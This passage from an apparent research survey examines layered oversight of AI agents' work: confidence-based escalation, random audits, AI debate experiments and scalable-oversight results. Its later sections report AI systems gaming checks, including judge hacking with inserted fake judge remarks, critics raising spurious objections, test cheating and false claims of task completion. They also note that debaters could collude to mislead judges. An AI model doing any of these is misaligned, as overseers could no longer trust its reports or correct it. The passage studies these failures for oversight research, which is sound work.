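The algorithm is guaranteed to keep both error rates near their targets for any stream of work, but the guarantee is loose. With 10% random checks and a step size of 0.05, it still allows a margin of about ten percentage points after 10,000 bad answers. In experiments by Kiyani and colleagues with both targets set at 5%, the final error rates on three levels of competition mathematics and on small sudoku puzzles were between 4.3% and 5.4%, much closer to the targets than the proof guarantees. These are averages over all the answers, so the error rate on a rare type of question could be much higher without anyone noticing.

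On the sudoku puzzles, a model proposed one digit at a time. Checking every digit with the strong check solved 44.2% of puzzles and took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, or 46% fewer. Using the weak check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, the reduction in strong checks was smaller. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8. The weak check was worse at separating right from wrong answers on those problems, often giving both similar scores. This is discouraging for layered pipelines in general, because expert time is scarcest for hard work.

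The strong check in these experiments was a program with the sudoku's solution or a model with the answer key. An expert reading the agent's paper has no such answer to check it against. The results show how much a good escalation rule can save when the last layer is almost always right.

A developer with past human verdicts can instead set the thresholds before starting. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) did this for model judges that compare two pieces of text. A cheap model judges first and passes the pair to a stronger model if its confidence is below its threshold. The strongest model can also decline to judge. To set each model's threshold, they took 500 pairs with human verdicts, started from the strictest threshold, and lowered it as long as a cautious estimate of disagreement with people stayed within their chosen limit.

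Researchers found that models were badly overconfident about whether people would agree with them. To correct this, they had the model imitate five human raters, each from a few examples of verdicts, and used the agreement among the imitations as its confidence. When the target was 90% agreement with people on summaries, this method met it in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. Using GPT-4's own confidence without adjustment met the target in only 42%.

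To reach this reliability, the models judged only 55.7% of the summaries and left the rest undecided. On conversations with chatbots, where the target was 80% agreement, they judged 79.1%, and the cheaper models handled most of those. In a layered pipeline, the undecided items would go to debate or to people. The guarantee covers only agreement with the majority of human raters, so it offers no protection where the majority is wrong. It also assumes that new items resemble those used to set the cutoffs.

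### Why the pipeline needs random audits

A pipeline without audits can badly mislead the people who run it. Rajput and colleagues had a small model solve school mathematics problems while another model accepted or rejected each solution without seeing the answer key. If it rejected one, a more capable model supplied a replacement. The researchers then trained the small model on the replacements, hoping that it would need fewer corrections over time. The training made the small model worse, but the error rate for delivered answers, as estimated by the verifying model, stayed at about 3%. Measured against the answer key, the error rate was between 14% and 32%.

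A stronger verifier misses fewer wrong answers, but it can use up the savings by escalating correct ones. On harder problems, the cheap verifier missed 42% of wrong answers, while two stronger ones missed only 5–9%. But one of the stronger ones rejected so many correct answers that it escalated 46% of all items, although only 39% were wrong.

A verifier's past results also become a less reliable guide when the model it checks improves. The same verifier accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers but 55% of those from a model nearly thirty times its size, probably because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing. An organisation that upgrades its agents should therefore expect its old thresholds to be too lenient, even if the new agents make fewer mistakes overall.

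Random audits estimate the error rate without relying on the checks being audited, but an audit of one batch is too small to estimate it well. In the cost example, if the 940 items that never reach an expert include 20 errors, an audit of 47 finds one on average and has a 36% chance of finding none. Even if the audit finds none, the 940 could plausibly include as many as 58 errors. After ten such batches, the expert would have audited 470 items and found about ten errors, enough to estimate the error rate at roughly 2%.

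Audits are more useful for counting errors than for removing them. In their simulation, Rajput and colleagues audited 40% of items at random and fed the corrections back into training. The share of wrong answers delivered fell only from 25% to 22%, because most of the audited items were ones the verifier already judged well. They suggest auditing the items the verifier is least certain about. That should find more errors per hour of expert time, but it would tend to miss the verifier's confident mistakes, so part of the sample has to stay random.

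An audited error is worth more if somebody asks how it got through and adds an automated test for it.

### What debate has to add in the middle

Debate is the natural choice for the middle layer because it costs more than a script and much less than a specialist. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* describes it as a richer form of the familiar safeguard that whoever produces the work doesn't also approve it. But most of the published schemes don't use debate, so including it needs to be justified.

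Debate saves money in the cost example. Without it, 300 doubtful items would go to the expert at a cost of $45,000. Debate costs $600 and leaves the expert 60 items, which cost $9,000 to review, so the total saving is $35,400. Debate would break even if it settled four items.

Accuracy is the harder requirement. Suppose debate gets 24 of its 240 verdicts wrong and the expert would have got 12 wrong. The pipeline then saves $35,400 but makes 12 more errors, a saving of $2,950 per extra error. If all the extra errors were false acceptances, each would cost $3,000 under the weights in the threshold example, slightly more than the saving. If debate got 30 wrong, the loss would be larger.

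Debate also has to beat cheaper ways of getting a second opinion. If one call to a stronger model costs $0.10, running it on the 300 doubtful items costs $30. Debate costs $570 more, so to justify the difference it has to spare the expert at least four more items than the single call would, with no more errors. Whether debate gives a judge something that a single strong model doesn't has to be tested, and the answer may vary with the kind of work.

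Some evidence suggests that debate works better when it is limited to doubtful items than when it is applied to every item. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) tested debate on a task in which models label how the parts of an argument relate to each other. A managing model gave a first verdict, and other models then debated it. Debating every item changed 249 labels for the better and 236 for the worse, a net gain of only 13. Where the first verdict was uncertain, debate brought up evidence that the managing model had missed, and the changes were clearly for the better. Where the first verdict was confident, debate changed 49 labels, 62% of them for the worse, because it made unlikely alternatives seem more plausible. When debate was restricted to the least certain cases, only 14% of items were debated.

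This supports starting with a check that uses fewer resources and using debate only for what that check could not settle. But the task was narrow, and the debaters were helping a model label text rather than helping a limited judge assess work beyond its ability.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the same argument. A leading model answers first, and other models join in only if it is uncertain. The gain in accuracy over the leading model alone is at least the product of three numbers: the share of items that are uncertain, the chance that at least one model has the right answer to such an item, and the improvement from debate when one does. If these were 30%, 50% and 20%, the gain would be at least three percentage points. The result assumes that debate does no harm on average when none of the models has the right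 answer. That assumption could fail if they all share a misconception, and debate might then only make the wrong answer look better supported.

The middle layer also needs a way to detect when it has failed to settle a question. Debate theory provides two signs, either of which could trigger escalation: the challenger can't locate the mistake it alleges, or the conclusion would fail if any one of its subclaims were wrong. Debate protocols reject arguments that fragile because there is no further reviewer to send them to. A pipeline can send them to the next layer instead, so that good work isn't rejected just because its argument is fragile.

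An unsettled debate can still save the specialist time. If the two systems end up disagreeing about one file in the agent's code, the specialist knows where to start reading. Halving the time for each of the 60 escalated items would save another $4,500. But the specialist may then look only at that file. The debaters may have missed the date column that reveals which tables the agent altered, and the specialist is the last person in the pipeline who could notice it.

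## Does debate help a weaker judge reach the right answer?

Debate is the first point on which advocates and sceptics of layered pipelines disagree. The theorems describe what ideal debaters could achieve, but a real judge reads arguments by today's models and may believe whichever is more persuasive. Researchers test this on questions whose answers they already know, counting how often a judge reaches the right verdict after a debate. The results range from large gains in accuracy to losses, and much of that variation comes from differences in how the experiments are set up.

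### Early gains from a hidden text

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran some of the first experiments, using questions about long stories, and found that short debates did not make people's answers more accurate. Julian Michael and colleagues did find a benefit in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their debaters could read the story but the judges could not, and the judges were right more often after a debate than after a consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in the consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence.

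Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, and judges did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

In both studies, the debaters supplied quotations to a judge who had no other access to the text. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). When the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate had a smaller lead over consultancy, and judges did not reliably do better with debate than when they answered alone.

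### A strong critic and a judge who checks

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues returned to the case where nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem. A second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed with the answer and why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the consultancy version, only the proposer spoke. The problems were 976 programming tasks and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one.

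Their main measure is macro-F1, which stops a judge from scoring well by accepting everything. F1 for correct answers is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false acceptances + false rejections), where a hit is a correct answer that the judge accepts. F1 for incorrect answers is calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is right 70% of the time. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

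| Debaters and judge | Task | Wrong verdicts, consultancy → debate | False acceptances, as a share of all verdicts | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 19.5% → 12.1% | 16.0% → 8.7% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 19.2% → 8.3% | 18.3% → 8.3% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 30.3% → 19.3% | 27.7% → 18.5% | +15.7 |
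| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 18.1% → 16.9% | 13.5% → 13.5% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 23.6% → 22.4% | 13.3% → 14.9% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mostly by reducing false acceptances. The share of wrong verdicts fell by 7 to 11 percentage points in those three, so the pattern doesn't depend on using macro-F1. A commenter on the forum post *When does debate help a weak judge* had objected that macro-F1 can make one random guesser look much better than another.

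Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separate these three pairings from the other two. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the answer alone, and the judge must check what the critic says. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage is not enough by itself.

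One programming task shows how debate can work. The program had to build a tree with n points whose branch sizes added up to a given total. It refused totals below n, but it should have refused any total below 2n − 1, the smallest possible. Working alone, the judge reran the examples from the task and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried three points and a total of 3, below the minimum of 5, and rejected the program.

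In a task from the gpt-oss pairing, the critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for 0 and approved the program with 99% confidence. In a model's review of sampled transcripts, this judge did some checking of its own in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate did not help, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues call the rule a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

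### One critique instead of a debate

The later speeches made almost no difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94–99% of the time. A single critique also costs less. With the Opus models, the critique and verdict cost about $0.76 per puzzle, compared with $1.55 for a full debate and $1.48 for a consultancy. With the larger Qwen models, the corresponding costs were 2.1, 5.9 and 3.5 cents. These figures exclude the cost of producing the answer. A second consultant did not have the same effect as a critic. It brought no clear gain in one Qwen pairing and made the judge worse in the other.

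The judge also added little to the critic's own verdict, and a developer could have used that verdict alone with nearly the same error rate. In the Gemini pairing, the critic misjudged 9.1% of answers and the judge misjudged 8.3% after the debate. For Opus the figures were 21.9% and 19.3%, and for the larger Qwen models they were 10.7% and 12.1%.

A separate judge is more valuable if the critic might lie, but this critic had no assigned side and could agree with a correct answer. The forum commenter called the arrangement "a scaffolded grader", and the reply conceded that it was not adversarial. The experiment therefore shows that a weak judge can use a capable and apparently sincere critic, but it doesn't test Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

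The critic also helped less when the judge was stronger. When the 122B model replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge, macro-F1 under consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while under debate it stayed at about 0.83. Debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. An organisation with access to a stronger judge may therefore gain little from debate, but scalable oversight is mainly for cases where no stronger judge is available.

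The judge's instructions also affected the results. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer and construct its own test, and the smaller Qwen judge sometimes reported nonexistent bugs in correct code. With simpler instructions, that judge did better under consultancy, and debate's lead shrank to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this smaller lead the more reliable estimate for that pairing.

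Faulty answer keys can distort such results. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, the judge's false acceptance rate was 90% with debate and 30% when it saw only the answer. The researchers traced the difference to faults in the benchmark. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge agreed, but this counted as an error on the benchmark. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

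### People judging debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government had banned them, and the false one was that it had funded research into them and then given up.

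Participants chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each defending an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

In the main result, 38 of 92 people (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. The debate corrected 19 people and misled 4. Another 80 people tried consultancy, which corrected 16 and misled 18, so the number of right answers fell from 41 to 39. The consultancy group's average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

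The group of 92 started below the 50% expected from guessing and did not finish far above it. Guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers out of 92 about 9% of the time. But another 232 people read debates of the same kind before discussing them, and across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain is smaller, but it comes from far more people, and their final accuracy is clearly better than guessing. It is less certain that debate works better than consultancy, where accuracy was 48.8%. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

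Debate seemed to help people most when they started with a mistaken view of the subject, such as believing that nobody had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. In the group of 92, these people's accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while accuracy among people who started with the right general view rose from 62% to 70%. Most people who started with the wrong view still chose the false statement after the debate.

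Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question, but this group was too small for the result to rule out guessing.

People's verdicts after a debate were more often right when they were more confident. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but left just 28% of the verdicts. In a layered pipeline, the other 72% would need a further check.

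### Model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight language models:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

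Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with consultancy, which lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

These models probably knew many of the answers from their training data, so a debate could teach them little, but it always gave them a well-argued case for the false statement. The people knew less and could learn more from a debate. The contrast between humans and models in the paper's title may therefore be due as much to prior knowledge as to how well each weighs arguments.

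Carro and colleagues tried to remove this difference by instructing models to hold a true or false general belief about each subject. Debate then made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when the belief was true, but lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8% when the belief was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. But they also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and they acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

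The smaller models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Without any implanted belief, Gemma was right 68% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83% and 42%. Judges swayed this much by order are hardly weighing the arguments. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may do better.

### Juries and voting

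Several judges can be more accurate than one if they are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. If each of three judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.586, the accuracy of the 324 people after a debate, this gives 62.8%. For p = 0.44, the accuracy of people who started with a mistaken general view, it gives about 41%, so voting makes such a group slightly less accurate.

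Carro and colleagues' results are close to these predictions. After the experiment, they sorted 216 participants, who had each judged alone, into 72 groups of three and counted the votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. It was right in 41.7% of the groups where most members had started with a mistaken general view. Giving more weight to confident voters produced the best result in the study, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%. But that final figure is 47 correct groups, compared with 45 under a simple majority, and the difference is too small to show that weighting helps.

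When people discussed a debate in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, although their confidence rose. Discussions between one person and two language models brought no clear improvement either.

Discussion could make panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies less accurate. The researchers gave some copies a true general belief and others a false one. When a panel of three had to reach agreement, the share of correct decisions fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

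Without that requirement, outvoted judges who were right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while outvoted judges who were wrong switched to it 17.7% of the time. The gap was similar in panels of seven, with rates of 16.5% and 8.6%. The difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests, so this is only weak evidence that correct minorities give way more easily.

Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave the members of these panels different personal backgrounds, so the gain may not come from the mix of models. Increasing panels from three to seven judges brought no reliable improvement.

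### Judges with strong opinions

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiments began with no strong opinion on the question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject people disagree about, COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about it. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim using reference sources, and judges could question the debaters between rounds.

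Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies, in which they heard from a single adviser. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the sceptics' result could be due to chance. People with mainstream views could still be misled by a single persuasive adviser, perhaps because the claims were more specific than their general beliefs.

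People's confidence was also more realistic after debates than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so people did only slightly better than that after debates, and worse after consultancies.

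Model judges benefited from debate here too. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as people were. Its accuracy reached 78.5% when the researchers gave it a human participant's background and beliefs and shared these with the debaters. The small model Qwen2.5-7B did 19 percentage points better with debate than with consultancy. The debaters could cite sources, so these results fit Carro and colleagues' suggestion that debate helps when it gives the judge new information.

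In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, the assigned answer was wrong about half the time, and their figures make it possible to separate the two cases. When the consultant defended the truth, judges were right in 84% of sessions. When it defended a falsehood, they were right in only 37%. If the consultant is right with probability q and judges behave the same way, their overall accuracy is

0.37 + 0.47q

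Consultancy's average accuracy reaches debate's 70% when q, the share of answers the system gets right, is about 0.7. Above that, consultancy would give better verdicts on average, and accepting every answer would do better still. Debate's advantage is on the items where the system is wrong. Debating everything could therefore reduce accuracy, because judges would sometimes reject correct answers after hearing a clever case against them. This is another reason to use debate only for doubtful items, or to let the critic agree with the system's answer.

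### When the gap between judge and debaters grows

All these judges faced today's models, but debate is also meant for systems much more capable than their overseers. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues try to measure what happens as that gap grows. They use Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected chance of winning of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

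Engels and colleagues had models, each rated for general ability, play a debate game as judges and as debaters, and measured how performance in each role changed with that rating. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges. More capable debaters did not do better overall. The researchers expected this of debaters, who argue against each other, so any gain in skill presumably helps both sides.

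As an invented example, suppose a judge as capable as the debaters picks the right side 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. If each point of general ability is worth half a point of judging skill, a judge 400 points less capable loses 200 points of judging skill. The odds fall to about 1.3 to 1, and the judge is right only 56% of the time. The slope for judges, which is one half here, therefore matters a lot even if the debaters' own performance stays flat.

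The researchers also consider chains of oversight, in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate succeeded more often than the other methods in the study at the same gap in ability, but its success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate also depends on both debaters trying to win, so it would fail if two copies of a model cooperated to mislead the judge.

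Other results fit a smooth curve less well. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found that debate could lower accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. The model judges in Carro and colleagues' own study loosely follow that pattern, because Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in ability and the small open models too far below them. Human judges benefited from debate even though they were presumably the furthest from the debaters in ability. A single scale of ability may therefore be a poor guide to who makes a good judge.

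### Why the results differ, and how to settle the question

Much of the disagreement between results comes from differences in what judges could find out alone. Debate helped when debaters could quote a story the judge could not see or sources the judge did not have, and when a critic noticed an error that the judge could have seen but missed. It helped little when judges already knew the answer or could check it as well as the critic.

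The agent's research paper falls between these cases. The judge may open every file, but nobody can read all the code and data in an hour, so most of it is hidden in practice. Debate should therefore help if the critic can find the file that matters, but a research note from November 2026 found little benefit when auditing research code.

Most experiments also let debaters argue much as they like, without the rules that theorists designed to expose a false step. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this kind of debate. Free-form debate could fail where a stricter protocol would work, or succeed even if the theorems' assumptions don't hold.

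Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that experiments on debate do not generalise to other protocols, and propose a common measure of how strongly a protocol favours honest systems over deceptive ones. A decisive experiment would need such a measure, and it would have to put the same work before similar judges under five conditions:

1. The judge checks the work alone, with the same amount of time.
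2. A strong model gives the verdict, with no separate judge.
3. The system that produced the work defends it.
4. A critic makes one statement, and may agree with the work.
5. The system and the critic hold a full debate.

The work could be short extracts from research papers, some with planted faults, so that the researchers know the right verdict. They would report false acceptances and false rejections separately and repeat the test with different shares of faulty work. They would also have to control for what the judge already knows. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes one way to do this, using page-long descriptions of fictional subjects that cannot have been in any model's training data.

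Such an experiment would have to be larger than most so far. It would need about 385 verdicts in each condition, or 1,925 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% accuracy. Judges would spend about 350 hours on these verdicts if each session took 11 minutes, as Rahman and colleagues recorded. Including experts, lay people and models as judges would multiply the number of verdicts needed.

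The most informative addition would be a critic told to mislead the judge in half the trials, by attacking sound work or defending faulty work, without the judge knowing which trials these were. If judges still reached verdicts as good after a single critique as after a full debate, there would be little reason to run the extra rounds. If accuracy fell sharply after a single critique but held up when the proposer could reply, rebuttals would be worth including wherever developers cannot trust the critic.

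## Which checks can be gamed by the system being checked?

Nobody had trained the AI debaters in these experiments against the judges they faced. A developer who uses a check as a training signal does train the model against that check, and over many rounds the model's answers shift towards those the check passes, whether or not they are correct.

Suppose that on some kind of hard question, 1% of a model's answers are right, 97% are wrong in ways the check catches, and 2% are wrong in ways it misses. The check gives the correct verdict on 98% of these answers. If training eliminates the kinds of answer the check rejects and leaves the rest in their original proportions, two thirds of the model's answers will be wrong, and the check will accept all of them. The check's accuracy will have fallen from 98% to 33%, although the check hasn't changed. On easy questions, where most passing answers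 are right, the same process does little harm.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, recorded this process at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge read each solution eight times, and the model's reward was the share of readings in which the judge decided the final answer was right. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

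Reward and accuracy rose together at first. Accuracy on new problems then peaked at 72.6% and declined, while the reward kept rising. By then the model wrote in an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts, sometimes declared a problem flawed, and inserted remarks written as if they came from the judge. Such remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Nobody had retrained the judge, so the change came entirely from its input. This is judge hacking, a form of reward hacking that exploits a judge's predictable errors.

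Skill at persuading the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics did. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, a model trained on the right answers did clearly worse on new problems, while a model trained on the judge's verdicts lost much less of its reward on them. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the judge has similar weaknesses on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few exploitable questions in a training set could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

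A developer with an answer key could stop training when the system's accuracy peaks. Open research questions have no answer key, so the only number the developer can see is the judge's approval, which keeps rising even after accuracy starts to fall.

### Training against people's approval

People make predictable errors too. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that RLHF can encourage outputs that are convincing but factually wrong. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because a convincing wrong answer earns as much approval as a right one. Models then were far weaker than today's, so we can't infer from the study how large the effect is now.

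Bowkis and colleagues give recent examples of errors that look good to a reader, including compelling but false mathematical proofs and reports that oversell unfinished work. Many of these are still fairly easy to catch, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify, partly because agents make mistakes that a human colleague would not. For example, an agent that writes a test for hidden scheming in another model might put the word "scheming" in the name of the test file, where the tested model can see it. A reviewer who has only checked work by people may never think to look at file names. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a tested model might recognise a test from clues no reviewer would examine.

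Training a model against a checker can also make its work clearer. *Prover-verifier games* are a training method that aims to make a model's solutions easier for a weaker checker to follow. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that this training also made solutions easier to check for human raters who were short of time. Average approval ratings will not show whether training has made work clearer or more misleading.

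A specialist who reviews only finished papers and never supplies a training reward does not train the model to exploit that specialist's habits. But if the model learned from other people's approval, it may already have learned what people in general overlook. Keeping the specialist's verdicts out of training therefore protects much less against errors that would fool almost anyone than against errors that exploit that specialist's habits.

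### Tests and graders

Automated tests aren't vulnerable to persuasion, but an agent may find a way to pass them without doing the work. Developers measure this with coding tasks that have no honest solution. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own 2026 reports, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures measure different things, so they don't show which model is more honest. Both companies have since released newer models.

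Impossible tasks also turn up in ordinary work, because people write contradictory requirements and faulty tests. Suppose 2% of the tasks in a project are impossible as written, and an agent fakes a pass on 45% of those. Then 9 of every 1,000 tasks end in a fake pass, and each fake pass hides a faulty task that the developer would have learned about if the agent had reported failure.

Training may also change a model's general goals. A model that has learned to seek a grader's approval could do well on every check it recognises but still serve its users badly when it does not expect to be graded.

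High average accuracy is little protection against such a model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* argues that a check needs a known limit on how often false work passes, whatever strategy the system uses. Its example is a conference schedule that an AI system says has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet 40 requirements about speakers and rooms. An organiser who always checks the same ten will never find a conflict among the other 30, and training the system on those verdicts won't penalise conflicts there. An organiser who picks a requirement at random has at least a one in 40 chance of finding a conflict if one exists, however the system produced the schedule.

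If a quarter of the requirements fail, 11 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding a failure. If only one fails, the organiser has to check 38 of the 40 to reach 95%, which saves only two checks. Random checks are therefore hard to game but poor at finding rare faults, such as a single error that would overturn an argument in a debate. A model judge provides no such limit on the chance of missing a fault unless somebody can establish how often the most misleading work would fool it.

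### Training with debate

Debate differs from these checks because the critic can train alongside the system it criticises. When the system finds a new way to mislead the judge, the critic can earn reward by pointing it out.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that an early attempt to train debaters, in 2023, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In the 2024 study, training models to debate copies of themselves on two-choice questions about stories made model judges more accurate, but training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the study could not show whether the training improved a model's own answers.

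In 2026, two groups trained models to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions before a weaker model acting as judge. Kenton and colleagues report that, in the study by Wells and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. If a critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution, training encourages it to attack correct solutions as much as wrong ones.

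How much it matters that good solutions are rejected depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. In training, a judge that rejects too many good solutions may still give them more reward on average than bad ones, so the solver can keep improving. But the same critic would be a nuisance when deciding whether to accept a finished paper, because it would have learned to get sound work rejected.

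In Kenton and colleagues' version, one model played both solver and critic. If six of the judge's eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers compared this with training against the judge alone, and with training on the right answers, which shows roughly how well the model could have done with perfect feedback:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
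|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell and the judge became less reliable |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Right answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the right answers. That gain is only two percentage points, based on four training runs with debate and three without. The statistical comparison treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The steadier accuracy is the more useful finding, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

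Debate also slowed the model's learning, because the researchers had to cut each training step to a quarter of its size to keep training stable with two players, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

The benefit also depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the debaters. They attribute some of the contrast with Wells and colleagues' results to that team's easier problems, most of which the starting model could already solve.

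The researchers had told the critic to confirm correct solutions and to raise only errors that affected the answer, but the reward overrode these instructions. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning and also quibbled about the wording of problems. This casts some doubt on the favourable results of Elasky and colleagues. Their untrained critic was useful because it appeared to give its sincere opinion, and training such a critic to win might remove that sincerity.

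The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts then deteriorated fastest with no critic, more slowly with a critic, and most slowly when the solver could also reply to the critic. With the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it did under the stronger judge with a critique alone. Under the stronger judge, adding a reply didn't help, so replies seem most useful when the judge can't check a critique itself. The transcripts were less encouraging, because the critic often bluffed and misquoted the solution, and the solver responded with accusations and capital letters.

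In a separate test, the solver was instructed to produce wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction too, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model that had acquired a lasting aim of its own during earlier training might not give it up so easily.

### When the judge's errors are predictable

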